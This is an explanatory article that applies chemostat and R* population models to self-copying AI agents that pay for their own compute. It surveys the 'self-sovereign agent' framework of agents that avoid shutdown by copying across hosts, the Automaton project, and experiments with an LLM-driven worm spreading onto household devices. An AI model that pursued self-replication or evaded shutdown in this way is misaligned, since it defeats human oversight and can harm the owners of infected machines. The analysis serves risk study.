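# How income and compute costs limit populations of self-copying AI agents: chemostat and R* models

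## Copies that pay for their own computers, and why ecology has a model for them

A self-copying AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that can start more copies of itself. Most agents run on machines that a person or company pays for, and the payer decides how many agents there are. Some developers have begun to build agents that sell their work, use the income to rent servers, and spend any surplus on starting more copies. The number of these copies depends on how much paid work is available, what computers cost, and how often copies break down or lose their accounts, rather than on an owner's budget.

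Ecology has a theory of populations that live on a limited supply of food. Its standard case is the chemostat, a vessel in which microbes grow on a steady inflow of nutrient. Its central quantity, R* (read "R-star"), is the level of food at which a population neither grows nor shrinks. To apply it to AI agents, we define a *copy* as one running instance of an agent, with its own compute (the processors and servers it runs on), that can earn money and pay for further instances. A *lineage* is all the copies descended from one original that share its model, costs and way of earning. N is the number of copies.

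### The self-sovereign agent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names and defines this kind of program. A self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties: it works without real-time oversight; it obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to need no fixed sponsor; it can move or copy itself between hosts, so that no single party can easily shut it down; and it can change its own methods when conditions change. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of progress toward such an agent.

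| Level | What the agent can do | Where it remains vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks on accounts and compute that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor stops the process or revokes the credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds money, buys services, and earns at least what it costs to run | The host closes the one instance or account, whatever the agent's balance |
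| 3. Replication-persistent | Rents new servers and moves its keys, memory and policies onto them | Takedowns outpace new instances, or its way of earning stops working |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also tests and installs changes to its own tools, code and strategy | No single organisation controls it |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for population size. Once an agent has saved more than a replication budget, it rents another server, copies its code and configuration there with ordinary deployment tools, and starts the program. Ordinary web software also adds servers when traffic rises, but Qu and colleagues call the agent's case reproduction rather than scaling because each new instance can earn, adapt and reproduce on its own.

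How independent the copies are depends on who holds the money. Each copy might keep its own wallet, all copies might share one wallet that the developer set up, or each might keep a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. Separate, untaxed wallets come closest to biology, since each copy's survival then depends on its own income. A shared wallet lets high earners support low earners, and a tax takes money that would have paid for more copies. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed arrangements to come first because developers profit from them, so the first real populations may fit the simplest ecological model rather loosely.

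In April 2026 Qu and colleagues saw no fully self-sovereign agents in existence. Part of their evidence was the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, on which the best agent had succeeded 2.5% of the time. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Qu and colleagues also objected that a success rate alone leaves out costs, and this objection still applies. An agent can finish a job and still lose money on it if the model calls and failed attempts cost more than the customer pays.

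### The Automaton

A working design, Conway Research's open-source program *Automaton*, appeared in February 2026. Its developer uses the pseudonym Sigil. The documentation defines an automaton partly by the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

When the program first starts, it creates a wallet on the Ethereum blockchain, obtains its own access key for computing services, and begins to follow a "genesis prompt", the opening instruction from its creator. It then runs in a loop. In each turn the model receives its credit balance and history, reasons about what to do, calls tools and reads the results. A well-funded automaton uses a frontier model. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks. At the next tier down, it does only minimal inference (running the model to produce output) while it looks for any source of revenue. It stops when its balance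 reaches zero. An automaton's running cost is therefore not quite constant, because one with little credit spends less, though presumably it also does worse work.

A successful automaton copies itself by opening a new sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), putting money in the child's wallet, and writing the child's genesis prompt. From then on the child must cover its own costs. The software records which automaton descends from which, and according to the documentation, selection determines which lineages survive. Every child inherits three fixed laws. The first forbids harm, even when the automaton's survival is at stake, and the second allows it to earn money only through honest work that others pay for voluntarily.

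On paper, this has elements of all four levels, including an agent's ability to edit its own code. But the automatons run on Conway Cloud, a service from the same developer, so one seller could shut them all down, as at Level 2. The supply of servers is a second possible limit on their numbers. Sigil announced the purchase of more physical servers to provide "more homes for automatons", so the number that could run there depended on a person's spending on hardware as well as the automatons' income.

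Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the project. ForkLog reported that he told Sigil it was a mistake to lengthen the feedback distance between humans and AIs. In Buterin's view, doing so today produces "slop" instead of solutions to people's problems, and with more powerful AI the danger becomes irreversible. His point about slop bears on the Automaton's own reasoning, which equates being paid with creating value. This dispute doesn't affect a population model, which depends only on income, so a copy that sells rubbish to willing buyers multiplies as well as one that sells something useful.

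### Infection and purchase

Programs can also multiply without paying for computers. A computer worm breaks into a machine, installs itself and moves on to the next. In 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that tailors its attack to each target using language models that anyone can download, which it runs on the machines it has already taken over.

Datacentre processors are the obvious target for such a worm, but Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether household devices would do instead. In one of several tests for Anthropic, a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) had to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, and succeeded on eight. In another, which Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday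 devices*, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes, at about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. That is about 34,000 tokens a day from about $825 of hardware.

The test of spreading began with a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. According to Nolan, when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman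 expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The researchers launched the agents with their own software and instructed them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. Saxton notes that they describe the results as an upper bound because of the open access, and they write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." The tests are decent evidence that a model can install and run itself on poor hardware. They are much weaker evidence about breaking in, and the pace of an infection depends heavily on that step. The doubling time of days that Zhou and Freeman give is therefore a forecast about a hypothetical worm.

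An infection spreads by reaching vulnerable machines. Each new infection leaves one fewer to infect, and security patches remove others. A copy could spread without earning any money, because the owner of the infected machine pays for the electricity. An agent that buys its compute needs a customer with money and a seller willing to accept payment from a program. Such sellers exist, and Qu and colleagues list services that accept cryptocurrency for model access, including OpenRouter. Patching every device would not stop this agent, because it doesn't rely on security flaws, but a slump in the price of freelance coding might. An agent could also do both, renting one server and stealing the next, but the two routes have different limits.

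A copy that pays for its own computer faces the same limit as a microbe in a vessel with a steady feed of sugar. The sugar arrives at a rate the microbes do not control. Each microbe takes some from the common pool, burns part of it to stay alive, and uses the rest to produce offspring. For the copy, the equivalent of sugar is *open work*, the dollar value of paid tasks on offer and not yet taken. Customers post new tasks each day. Each copy takes some, spends part of the income on rent and model fees, and uses the surplus to buy another copy. In both cases, members of the population compete by drawing on the same supply, even if they never meet.

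The comparison between copies and microbes is imperfect. A copy can run for months on savings, while most microbes would starve without food for that long. Customers may buy more when the price drops, whereas a sugar feed has no such response. A copy can also switch to a different kind of work within a day. These differences are reasons to check the model against actual markets, and some require extra terms, but the basic accounting of supply, upkeep and reproduction still applies.

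### Growth per member, limiting resource, density dependence, steady state

Growth per member is births minus losses in a period, divided by population size. If a population of 200 copies has 6 new ones start and 4 stop in one day, its growth per member is (6 − 4)/200, or 0.01 per day. A population of 2,000 with 60 starts and 40 stops has the same growth per member, though it gains ten times as many copies. If growth per member stays constant, the population grows exponentially, and at 0.01 per day it doubles about every 69 days.

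A population's growth rate rarely stays constant, because some supply runs short. The supply whose shortage holds growth down is called the *limiting resource*. Microbes short of sugar, for example, don't grow faster when given more salt. For copies that pay for their own computers, the limiting resource is most likely paid work or compute. It is paid work where anyone can rent a server at the going price, and compute on a small cloud with no free machines.

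*Density dependence* means that growth per member changes with the size of the population. Suppose customers spend $1,000 a day on one kind of task, the copies share it equally, and each copy costs $8 a day to run. With 50 copies, each earns $20 a day and has $12 left to put towards a new copy. With 100, each earns $10 and has $2 left. At 125 nothing is left, even though each copy does its job as well as before. Biologists see the same pattern in the laboratory. *A Combined Experimental and Mathematical Study of The Evolution of Microbial Community* (2024), on strains of *Staphylococcus* bacteria, treats the carrying capacity, which is the largest sustainable population, as proportional to the abundance of resources, with the growth rate approaching zero as the population nears it. Density dependence can also mean that growth per member rises with numbers, when members help each other.

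The usual way to write this down goes back to the ecologist Robert MacArthur. *Les Houches lectures on Theoretical Ecology* (2025) gives the equations for many species and many resources. For one of each they reduce to

dN/dt = N · g(R)

dR/dt = F(R) − u · N · R

Here R is the amount of resource present, g(R) is growth per member, F(R) is the rate of supply, and u measures how fast each member takes up the resource. Because g depends on R but not directly on N, members slow each other's growth only by lowering R. This is how the copies in the example above competed without meeting.

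The system is in a *steady state* when both rates of change are zero. Individual copies can still start and stop. For example, a population of 500 copies with 10 starts and 10 stops a day is in a steady state if the stock of open work is also constant. For a population that survives, the first equation then gives g(R) = 0, and R* is the value of R that satisfies this.

### What researchers have worked out so far

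Research on AI agents covers most of these pieces separately. Qu and colleagues give two break-even conditions. Revenue must at least cover operating cost, and new instances must appear faster than takedowns remove them. Neither condition includes the number of copies. They do predict that cheap replication will push down freelance wages, but they treat this as a harm to human workers and do not consider that it would also reduce the agents' own revenue.

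*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) gives a theory of when a population of hacking agents takes off, assuming that resources stay plentiful. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulates a fleet of servers that pay their own rent and spawn others. In that simulation, the income per server stayed roughly the same as the fleet grew.

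In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents are selected by income, since bankrupt agents drop out and wealthy ones become parents of new agents, but the designers set the maximum population. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies small groups of agents competing for a resource of limited capacity. Whether greater sophistication helps or harms the group depends on the ratio of capacity to population. The experimenters choose the number of agents, so scarcity cannot change that number.

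We still need a model in which copies, as they multiply, use up the income that pays for more copies. R* theory provides the equivalent for organisms, but no published work appears to have applied it in full to AI agents. The formulas for copies in the sections below are therefore new derivations from the ecological theory, except where they are credited to a named author.

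## The chemostat: when a population is washed out and what food level it leaves behind

A chemostat is a stirred vessel that keeps microbes growing for days or weeks at a rate the experimenter chooses. A pump feeds in fresh medium (water with dissolved nutrients), and an overflow lets out an equal volume of culture, including cells and unused nutrients. The outflow removes the same fraction of the cells every hour, so the population lasts only if the cells divide fast enough to replace those lost.

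Jacques Monod, a biochemist in Paris, published the technique in 1950. Novick and Szilard developed it independently in Chicago and named the device in *Experiments with the Chemostat on Spontaneous Mutations of Bacteria* (1950). Air bubbling through their 20 cubic centimetres of culture kept the bacteria evenly spread. They supplied plenty of every nutrient except tryptophan, an amino acid that their strain of *E. coli* could not make. By keeping tryptophan scarce, they could hold the bacteria's protein production at a tenth of its usual rate for as long as they liked.

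### How growth depends on food

To predict whether the cells can keep up with the outflow, we need to know how fast they divide at each level of food. Novick and Szilard measured this by putting about 100 bacteria per cubic centimetre into ordinary flasks with different amounts of tryptophan and counting the living cells over time. At the lowest concentrations, the growth rate rose in proportion to the tryptophan. It reached half its maximum at about 1 microgram per litre, or about three molecules of tryptophan in a volume the size of one bacterium. Above 10 micrograms per litre, more tryptophan made no noticeable difference.

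The usual formula for a curve of this shape is Monod's:

μ = μ_max · S/(K + S)

Here μ is the growth rate per cell before any losses, S is the concentration of the limiting nutrient, and μ_max is the maximum growth rate. K is the nutrient concentration at which cells grow at half that rate. If K is 10 mg per litre, cells grow at 50% of their maximum when S is 10 and at 91% when S is 100.

Biochemists use the same formula for enzymes, where it follows from a theory of how molecules bind, but for whole cells it is just a curve that fits the data. In *The Growth of Bacterial Cultures*, Monod wrote that studying growth laws for their own sake had "repeatedly proved sterile".

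In *The last generation of bacterial growth in limiting nutrient*, Monod's formula described well how bacterial growth slowed in a closed culture as the ammonium chloride ran out. A nutrient that is almost gone is hard to measure, so the researchers inferred how much remained from the density of the culture, assuming that each unit of nutrient yields the same mass of cells. That assumption looks sound over the range that matters, because the final density was proportional to the starting amount of ammonium chloride up to about 2 millimoles per litre.

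### Washout, and the food that remains

Let N be the mass of cells per litre and S0 the nutrient concentration in the feed. The *dilution rate* D is the flow divided by the volume of the vessel. If 10 litres an hour pass through a 20-litre vessel, D is 0.5 per hour. The *yield* Y is the mass of cells that grows from each unit of nutrient. The chemostat equations are then

dS/dt = D(S0 − S) − μN/Y

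dN/dt = (μ − D)N

In the nutrient equation, the feed adds D·S0, the outflow removes D·S, and the cells consume μN/Y. In the cell equation, births add μN and the outflow removes D·N.

Suppose a few cells enter a vessel that has none. They eat too little to change the nutrient level, which is still S0, so they grow at the rate μ_max·S0/(K + S0). If D is lower than this, they multiply. If D is equal or higher, the population disappears, which microbiologists call *washout*:

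D ≥ μ_max · S0/(K + S0)

Suppose μ_max = 1 per hour, K = 10 mg/L, S0 = 100 mg/L and Y = 0.5. Washout then occurs at D = 100/110, or about 0.91 per hour. At D = 1.2 per hour, even with food at the feed concentration, the population shrinks at a net rate of about 0.29 per hour and halves roughly every 2.4 hours. Even a richer feed could not prevent washout, because D exceeds μ_max, the fastest rate at which the cells can divide.

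Below the washout rate the vessel settles into a steady state. The cell equation then requires μ = D, since N is not zero. Putting in Monod's formula gives μ_max·S = D(K + S), and solving for S gives the level of nutrient that remains in the vessel:

S* = K·D/(μ_max − D)

This is the chemostat's R*. The nutrient equation, with μ = D, reduces to D(S0 − S*) = D·N/Y, and so

N = Y(S0 − S*)

MIT OpenCourseWare derives the same two results and notes that they predict a species' steady state at any dilution rate once its K, μ_max and yield are known. The washout condition also simplifies, because the population survives if S0 is greater than S*. The feed must therefore have a higher nutrient concentration than the one at which the cells only just replace themselves.

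At D = 0.5 in the example, S* is 10 mg/L and N is 45 mg/L. Doubling the feed concentration to 200 mg/L raises N to 95 mg/L but leaves S* at 10 mg/L. The table gives the results for other dilution rates.

| D (per hour) | S* (mg/L) | N with a feed of 100 mg/L | N with a feed of 200 mg/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 49.4 | 99.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 45 | 95 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 5 | 55 |
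| 0.93 | 133 | 0 (washout) | 34 |

Novick and Szilard explained why doubling the nutrient supply leaves no more nutrient in the vessel in the end. Just after the change, the vessel still holds 45 mg/L of cells, which eat 45 mg/L of nutrient an hour, while the feed brings in 95 mg/L an hour more than the outflow removes. The nutrient level therefore starts to rise by 50 mg/L an hour, and the cells begin to divide faster than the outflow removes them. As their numbers grow, they eat more, so the nutrient level falls again and their growth slows. This continues until the nutrient level is back at 10 mg/L, the only level at which the cells divide at exactly 0.5 per hour.

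The core result of the theory is that the food supply sets how many cells live in the vessel, while the rate at which cells are lost sets how much food they leave behind. The formula for S* contains D and the two constants of the growth curve, but not S0 or Y. So if one strain builds twice as many cells as another from each milligram of sugar, and both have the same growth curve, its population is twice as large but it leaves the same amount of sugar.

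The table also shows that a population close to washout is more sensitive to changes in the feed. Doubling the feed slightly more than doubles the number of cells at D = 0.5, but multiplies it by eleven at D = 0.9, where nearly all of the original feed was needed to keep the cells at break-even. The washout rate itself rises only from 0.91 to 0.95 when the feed doubles.

Novick and Szilard measured a maximum growth rate of about 0.86 per hour for their strain and a K of about 1 microgram of tryptophan per litre. If the strain follows Monod's curve, it leaves 1.4 micrograms per litre at D = 0.5. They calculated that a feed of 100 micrograms per litre supports 50 million bacteria per cubic centimetre, and a feed of 1,000 supports 500 million. The leftover concentration is the same with both feeds, so the bacteria eat all but about 0.14% of the tryptophan in the richer one.

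### From the chemostat to carrying capacity

The chemostat equations contain no term for crowding, yet the population stops growing at a definite size. To see why, add up the nutrient in the vessel and the nutrient that went into making the cells, S + N/Y. Eating only moves nutrient from one part of this sum to the other. The total therefore drifts towards S0 at the rate D, whatever the cells do, and after a few vessel volumes have flowed through it is very nearly there. From then on S = S0 − N/Y, and growth per member is

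μ(S0 − N/Y) − D

where μ(S0 − N/Y) means the growth rate at that nutrient level. Growth per member falls as N rises, and this density dependence comes entirely from the shared food.

Lindström (2026), in *Ecological systems in a modeling perspective*, uses this step to connect the chemostat with the older *logistic equation*, in which growth per member falls in a straight line as the population rises. If growth is proportional to the nutrient, μ = aS, the expression above becomes aS0 − D − aN/Y. It reaches zero at N = Y(S0 − D/a), which is the carrying capacity. People who use the logistic equation often choose the carrying capacity as a separate number. In the chemostat it follows from the feed, the yield, the growth curve and the losses, so one can calculate how it changes when any of these does.

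### Laboratory tests

Herbert, Elsworth and Telling published the classic test of the theory in *The continuous culture of bacteria* (1956). They grew the bacterium *Aerobacter cloacae* with glycerol as the limiting nutrient and measured the cells and the leftover glycerol at a series of dilution rates. The results agreed reasonably well with the equations.

Later work only partly supported the theory. Lipe grew microbes in continuous culture and found a maximum growth rate of 0.69 per hour, both in closed batches and under flow. Growth levelled off as the nutrient level rose, as the theory predicts. But none of the formulas that Lipe tried, including Monod's, matched the measured curve, and the cells washed out more slowly than predicted. An error in the maximum growth rate is unlikely to explain the slow washout, because both methods gave the same value. It is more likely that some cells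 avoided being carried out by the flow.

The leftover food level S* is fixed as long as the growth rate rises with food and the loss rate doesn't depend on the feed. A different rising growth curve changes the formula for S* but not this result. Cells that escape the flow are a bigger problem than a different growth curve, because they change the loss rate.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the vessel is perfectly mixed, one nutrient limits growth, the flow is constant, and the cells are identical. Real vessels depart from each of these assumptions to some extent.

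Cells often stick to the glass, where the flow can't carry them off. *Biofilm Formation and Chemostat Dynamics* (Bryers) modelled this wall growth, and its predictions compared well with two published experiments in which a thick layer of cells had formed. *Random chemostats with competition and different kinetics to investigate the growth* (López-de-la-Cruz, Rivero and Takaessu, 2026) divides the microbes of the gut into floating and attached cells. Both groups eat the same food, and cells move between them at fixed rates, but only the floating cells leave with the flow. However rich the feed, the population is sure to die out if the maximum growth rate is less than the death rate plus the outflow rate times the smallest share of cells that can be afloat. With a poor feed, smaller losses can also cause it to die out.

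One simulated population could grow at a rate of at most 0.6, while the outflow rate was 0.95. Without attachment to the walls, the outflow alone would have washed it out. With attachment, as few as 31% of the cells could be afloat, which lowered the minimum loss through the outflow to 0.29. The population still died out because the cells also had a death rate of 0.4, which brought the minimum total loss to 0.69, above the maximum growth rate.

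Poor mixing can have the opposite effect and wash a population out at a lower flow. *Hydrodynamic flow in the gut hinders the fixation of beneficial mutants* (Alexandre, Loverdo and Bitbol, 2026) models the first part of the colon as a channel. Food enters at one end with hardly any bacteria in it, and gut contractions only partly mix the contents. Bacteria near the entrance get the most food, but the flow keeps pushing them downstream. If the flow is too fast for the mixing to carry enough of them back, they wash out even though the channel is full of food. By the chemostat formula, a perfectly mixed vessel of the same length would tolerate a flow about four and a half times as fast as the channel does with the paper's values for growth rate and mixing. So the washout rate depends on the mixing as well as on the flow and the growth curve.

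The assumption of one limiting nutrient fails when the feed is so rich that something else runs short. In the ammonium experiment, the final density stopped rising in proportion to the starting ammonium concentration once that concentration passed about 2 millimoles per litre. In a chemostat fed beyond that point, most of any extra ammonium would stay in the liquid, so the leftover ammonium would rise while the population held steady, the reverse of the textbook result. The fixed S* therefore applies only to whichever nutrient is limiting at the time.

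The effect of variation over time depends on whether the flow or the food varies. Losses are proportional to D, so while a population is rare and the food level is steady, fast and slow spells of flow average out. López-de-la-Cruz and colleagues prove something close to this for their gut model. An earlier condition that guaranteed extinction used the slowest possible flow, but they show that the outflow term can use the average flow instead. In one of their simulations, the inflow rate could vary between 0.07 and 0.87 and the microbes survived, though this wasn't a severe test because the cells' maximum growth rate was 3.8.

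Cells grow more slowly on average when food fluctuates than when it stays at the same average level, because Monod's curve flattens as food increases. In the worked example, a steady nutrient level of 10 mg/L would give a growth rate of 0.5 per hour. If the level instead spent half its time at zero and half at 20 mg/L, the average would still be 10 mg/L, but the cells would grow at 0 half the time and 0.67 per hour the other half, which averages 0.33. At a dilution rate of 0.4 per hour, they would survive at the steady level but die out at the fluctuating one.

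In ecosystems with several species, random variation in the environment can drive out species that would persist in constant conditions, according to *Dynamics of stochastic microorganism flocculation models* (Hening and Nguyen, 2025). It can also allow species to survive that the others would have eliminated.

*A discrete one-species chemostat model with delayed response in the growth* (2025) models a single species whose growth lags behind its feeding. If the food supply follows a regular cycle, the population either persists or dies out. An irregular supply allows a third outcome, in which the population doesn't stay above any minimum level but doesn't die out for good. This is possible only in theory, where a concentration can fall arbitrarily low and still recover. Lindström points out that a real vessel holds a whole number of cells, and that a population that reaches zero stays there.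 Strictly speaking, then, no finite population has a permanent steady state, though a large one may stay close to its carrying capacity for a very long time.

Steady conditions are hard to maintain, so most laboratories don't use chemostats. Instead, they let a culture grow in a closed vessel and move a small part of it to fresh medium every day or two, a routine biologists call serial dilution. In *Mathematical modeling and intuition in microbiology*, Lopez and Erez (2026) describe adapting a chemostat model to this routine. Changing the nutrient supply didn't affect species diversity in the chemostat version, but under serial dilution, diversity could collapse when they added nutrients and recover when they added still more.

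They trace this to what they call the early-bird effect. A species that grows quickly while food is plentiful becomes so numerous that it also eats much of the food that other species, cell for cell, do better on. More food at the start gives it a longer lead, until growth rates reach their maximum. Later experiments on gut bacteria supported the idea. Under serial dilution, even a single species leaves no fixed level of food, because the food goes from plentiful to nearly gone in every round. The claim that supply has no effect on the resource level therefore applies only when feeding and loss are continuous.

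Stability also depends on whether the food comes from outside or reproduces itself, as prey does. *Resource supply dynamics control stability and chaos in complex ecosystems* (Rowland-Chandler, Goyal and Shou, 2026) simulated communities of many species on both kinds of resource. With self-renewing resources, the communities could go from stable to chaotic, with populations rising and falling unpredictably. With an outside supply, they stayed stable under a wider range of conditions and showed no chaotic phase. A steady inflow prevents consumers from eliminating a resource, and it keeps small changes in consumption from causing large swings in a scarce one.

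Some real microbial communities keep fluctuating even when their nutrients come from an outside supply. Rowland-Chandler and colleagues suggest that other causes may be responsible, such as changes in acidity or the pulses of serial dilution. Their result is about large communities, so it gives some evidence that the chemostat's steady state isn't limited to one species on one nutrient. Paid work that customers post whether or not anyone took the last task is more like an outside supply than like prey.

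The hardest of the four conditions to maintain is that the cells stay identical. Novick and Szilard ran their original strain for ten days at D = 0.5 and found that a mutant had replaced it. The mutant grew about five times as fast as the original at very low tryptophan levels, but they found no difference in growth rate at high levels. On Monod's curve this corresponds to a K about one-fifth as large, which would lower the leftover tryptophan from 1.4 micrograms per litre to about 0.3, too little for the original strain to replace its losses. With a feed of about 1,000 micrograms per litre, the number of bacteria would have risen by only about 0.1%, so counting cells would not have detected the takeover.

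## The survival condition for a copy that rents its compute

A chemostat's pump removes cells whether they are well fed or starving. A copy on a rented server can stop because its lease runs out and it has no money for another, or because something stops it before the lease ends, such as a hardware fault, a closed account or a host that notices it and shuts it down. The simplest model of such copies tracks how many leases they hold.

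### Leases bought and leases ended

Suppose that one lease runs one copy, costs b dollars in advance and lasts T days. A copy that earns f dollars a day and spends all of it on leases buys f/b leases a day. If it earns $30 a day and a lease costs $300, it buys one every ten days. Some leases renew the copy's own server and others start new copies, but the number of running copies depends only on the total. Meanwhile, a fraction 1/T of the leases run out each day, and shutdowns, bans and faults stop a further fraction m of the copies. The population therefore changes at the rate

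dN/dt = N · (f/b − 1/T − m)

The running cost c is the price of a lease divided by its length. So b = cT, and 1/T is the same as c/b. Substituting this gives

dN/dt = N · [(f − c)/b − m]

In the second form, a copy first pays its running cost and then spends the surplus, f − c, on new copies at b dollars each.

Microbiologists describe the upkeep of cells in the same two ways. *Bioenergetic Controls on Microbial Ecophysiology in Marine Sediments* explains that in Herbert's approach, a cell maintains itself by consuming its own mass, so upkeep acts as a negative growth rate and continues even without food. In Pirt's approach, the cell uses some of the food it takes in for upkeep. For copies, the two approaches give identical results as long as b = cT, because renewing a copy then costs the same as making a new one.

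The rented servers that Dogariu and Pouwelse simulated fit this version well. A 30-day lease costs €98, or €3.27 a day. But starting a new copy often requires things that renewing a lease doesn't, such as a new account or a deposit. If these cost s dollars, then b = cT + s, and the second equation still holds for copies that at least cover their running cost.

The copying cost should also include failed attempts. For copies that buy servers, if half of all $300 attempts fail, each working copy costs $600 on average. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) measures births in a similar way, with computation in place of money. Each program in a population of fixed size receives the same compute budget, and the compute needed for one replication limits how many offspring it can produce. Only viable offspring count, so a program that uses little compute per copy gains nothing if the copies don't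 work.

Crawley and Tanaka add a unit to their population only when a new system is active and can help to add more, and they count a controller and its internal subagents as one unit. The same rule works here if the unit must also be able to earn. A rented server with the agent's files on it doesn't count as a copy until it meets these conditions.

### How open work becomes income

Income depends on how much open work there is. Suppose a copy earns v dollars a day while it is working, but first has to find each task, and that searching takes less time when more work is on offer. Earning one dollar takes 1/v days of work plus h/(vW) days of search, where W is the open work and h is the level at which searching takes as long as working. The income per day is one dollar divided by the sum of these times:

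f(W) = vW/(h + W)

This is the same curve as Monod's for bacteria. The search argument is a reason to expect it for agents, but nobody has measured it. Real income may also depend on reviews or on how a platform ranks its sellers.

Customers post A dollars of new work a day, a fraction e of the open work lapses each day, and each copy takes f(W). Open work therefore changes at the rate

dW/dt = A − eW − N · f(W)

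*Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) recommends this kind of linear supply, a constant inflow minus a fixed fraction of the stock, for nutrients that come from outside. With no consumers, the resource would reach a level called the *supply point*, which here is A/e.

| In the chemostat | For copies | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrient concentration, S | Open work, W | Varies |
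| Feed concentration, S0 | Open work in an empty market, A/e | $20,000 |
| Nutrient supply, D·S0 | Inflow of new work, A | $10,000 a day |
| Outflow of unused nutrient, at rate D | Expiry of open work, at rate e | 0.5 per day |
| Food eaten per cell | Income per copy, f(W) | Up to v = $40 a day |
| Half-saturation level, K | Open work at which income is half of v, h | $2,000 |
| Cells grown per unit of food, Y | Copies started per dollar, 1/b | 1/300 |
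| Upkeep of a living cell | Running cost, c | $10 a day |
| Outflow of cells, at rate D | Loss rate, m | 0.01 per day |
| Leftover food, S* | Break-even level of open work, W* | $963 |

The numbers in the last column are round and purely illustrative. The table also shows that a chemostat's outflow removes cells and unused food at the same rate, while in a market copies are lost and work expires at separate rates.

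The amount of open work also adjusts much faster than the number of copies. With these values, it returns most of the way to balance within a few days of a disturbance, while the population takes at least nine days to double. MacArthur relied on a similar difference in speed to simplify his equations. His method, described in *Stability and feasibility of Microbial Consumer-Resource Model* (Faul, Richard and colleagues, 2026), treats the resource as always in balance with the current number of consumers.

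### The break-even income

The population holds steady when (f − c)/b equals m. Solving for income gives

f* = c + mb

In the example, f* is 10 + 0.01 × 300, or $13 a day. The budget of a single copy gives the same figure. At a loss rate of 0.01 per day, a copy lasts 100 days on average. In that time it spends $1,000 on running costs and must spend another $300 on one successor, or the lineage shrinks. It therefore has to earn $1,300 in 100 days, or $13 a day.

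The formula somewhat overstates the cost if leases have a fixed length. It assumes that a constant fraction of leases run out each day, so a lease that has already run for 29 days has as much time left, on average, as a new one, and every shutdown wastes a full $300. A fixed 30-day lease is about half used when a shutdown comes. For fixed leases the break-even income is mb/(1 − exp(−mT)), or $11.57 here. Another $143 of set-up cost per copy would raise it to the simpler formula's $13, so that formula is adequate for rough estimates.

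The break-even income has a close equivalent in Pirt's equation for cells, which Rebnegger, Coltman and colleagues (2024), in *Protein production dynamics and physiological adaptation of recombinant Komagataella phaffii*, used to study a yeast that secretes an antibody. The equation divides the glucose that cells consume among growth, maintenance and product. For copies, the corresponding division is

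income = (birth rate × b) + c + payments to an owner

If births just replace losses, the birth rate is m, and with no owner to pay, this is f*.

Ecologists sometimes call this entire threshold the "maintenance cost". *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle* (Marsland, Cui and Mehta, 2019) defines it in MacArthur's model as the consumption above which a population grows. By that definition, a copy's maintenance cost is $13, because it includes the copy's share of the cost of replacing lost copies as well as its $10 in server and model fees.

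### The break-even level of open work

The copies' R* is the level of open work at which a copy earns f*. Setting vW/(h + W) equal to f* and solving for W gives

W* = h · f*/(v − f*)

This is 2,000 × 13/27, or about $963. A copy then works about a third of the time and spends the rest looking for tasks. If f* is at least v, no amount of open work is enough for a copy to survive.

As with leftover food in the chemostat, W* doesn't depend on the supply. The supply determines whether the lineage can survive at all. The first few copies take so little that open work stays close to A/e, so they multiply only if an empty market pays more than the break-even income:

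f(A/e) > f*

This is the same as requiring A/e to exceed W*. In the example, A/e is $20,000, and at that level a copy earns about $36 a day. Its surplus of about $26 pays for a new copy about every 11 days. With 1% of copies lost each day, the population grows by 7.8% a day and doubles in about 9 days. Growth slows as the copies use up the open work, and stops when W reaches $963.

The lineage would die out if customers posted less than e·W*, or about $480, of new work a day. It would also die out if the loss rate reached 0.088 per day, because copies would then last only about 11 days on average, which is how long each needs to pay for a successor. Even unlimited open work would raise this washout threshold only to 0.1 per day, because a copy earns at most $40.

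### The two conditions for a self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues require that revenue cover operating cost and that new instances appear faster than existing ones are taken down. They divide operating cost into model inference, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and wasted attempts, all of which belong in c. Their revenue condition is therefore f ≥ c, which leaves out mb, the cost of replacing lost copies.

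If each copy in the example earns $12 a day, it meets the first condition with $2 a day to spare. At that rate, a copy needs 150 days to pay for a new one, but copies last only 100 days on average. Although every copy makes a profit while it runs, the population shrinks by a third of a percent a day and halves in about seven months.

For a single agent, Qu and colleagues' first condition is reasonable. They use it for Level 2, before an agent can replicate. The replacement cost matters at Level 3, which their second condition covers. However, they don't relate the rate of new instances to income. If the surplus is the only source of money for copying, that rate is (f − c)/b, and the second condition becomes

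(f − c)/b > m

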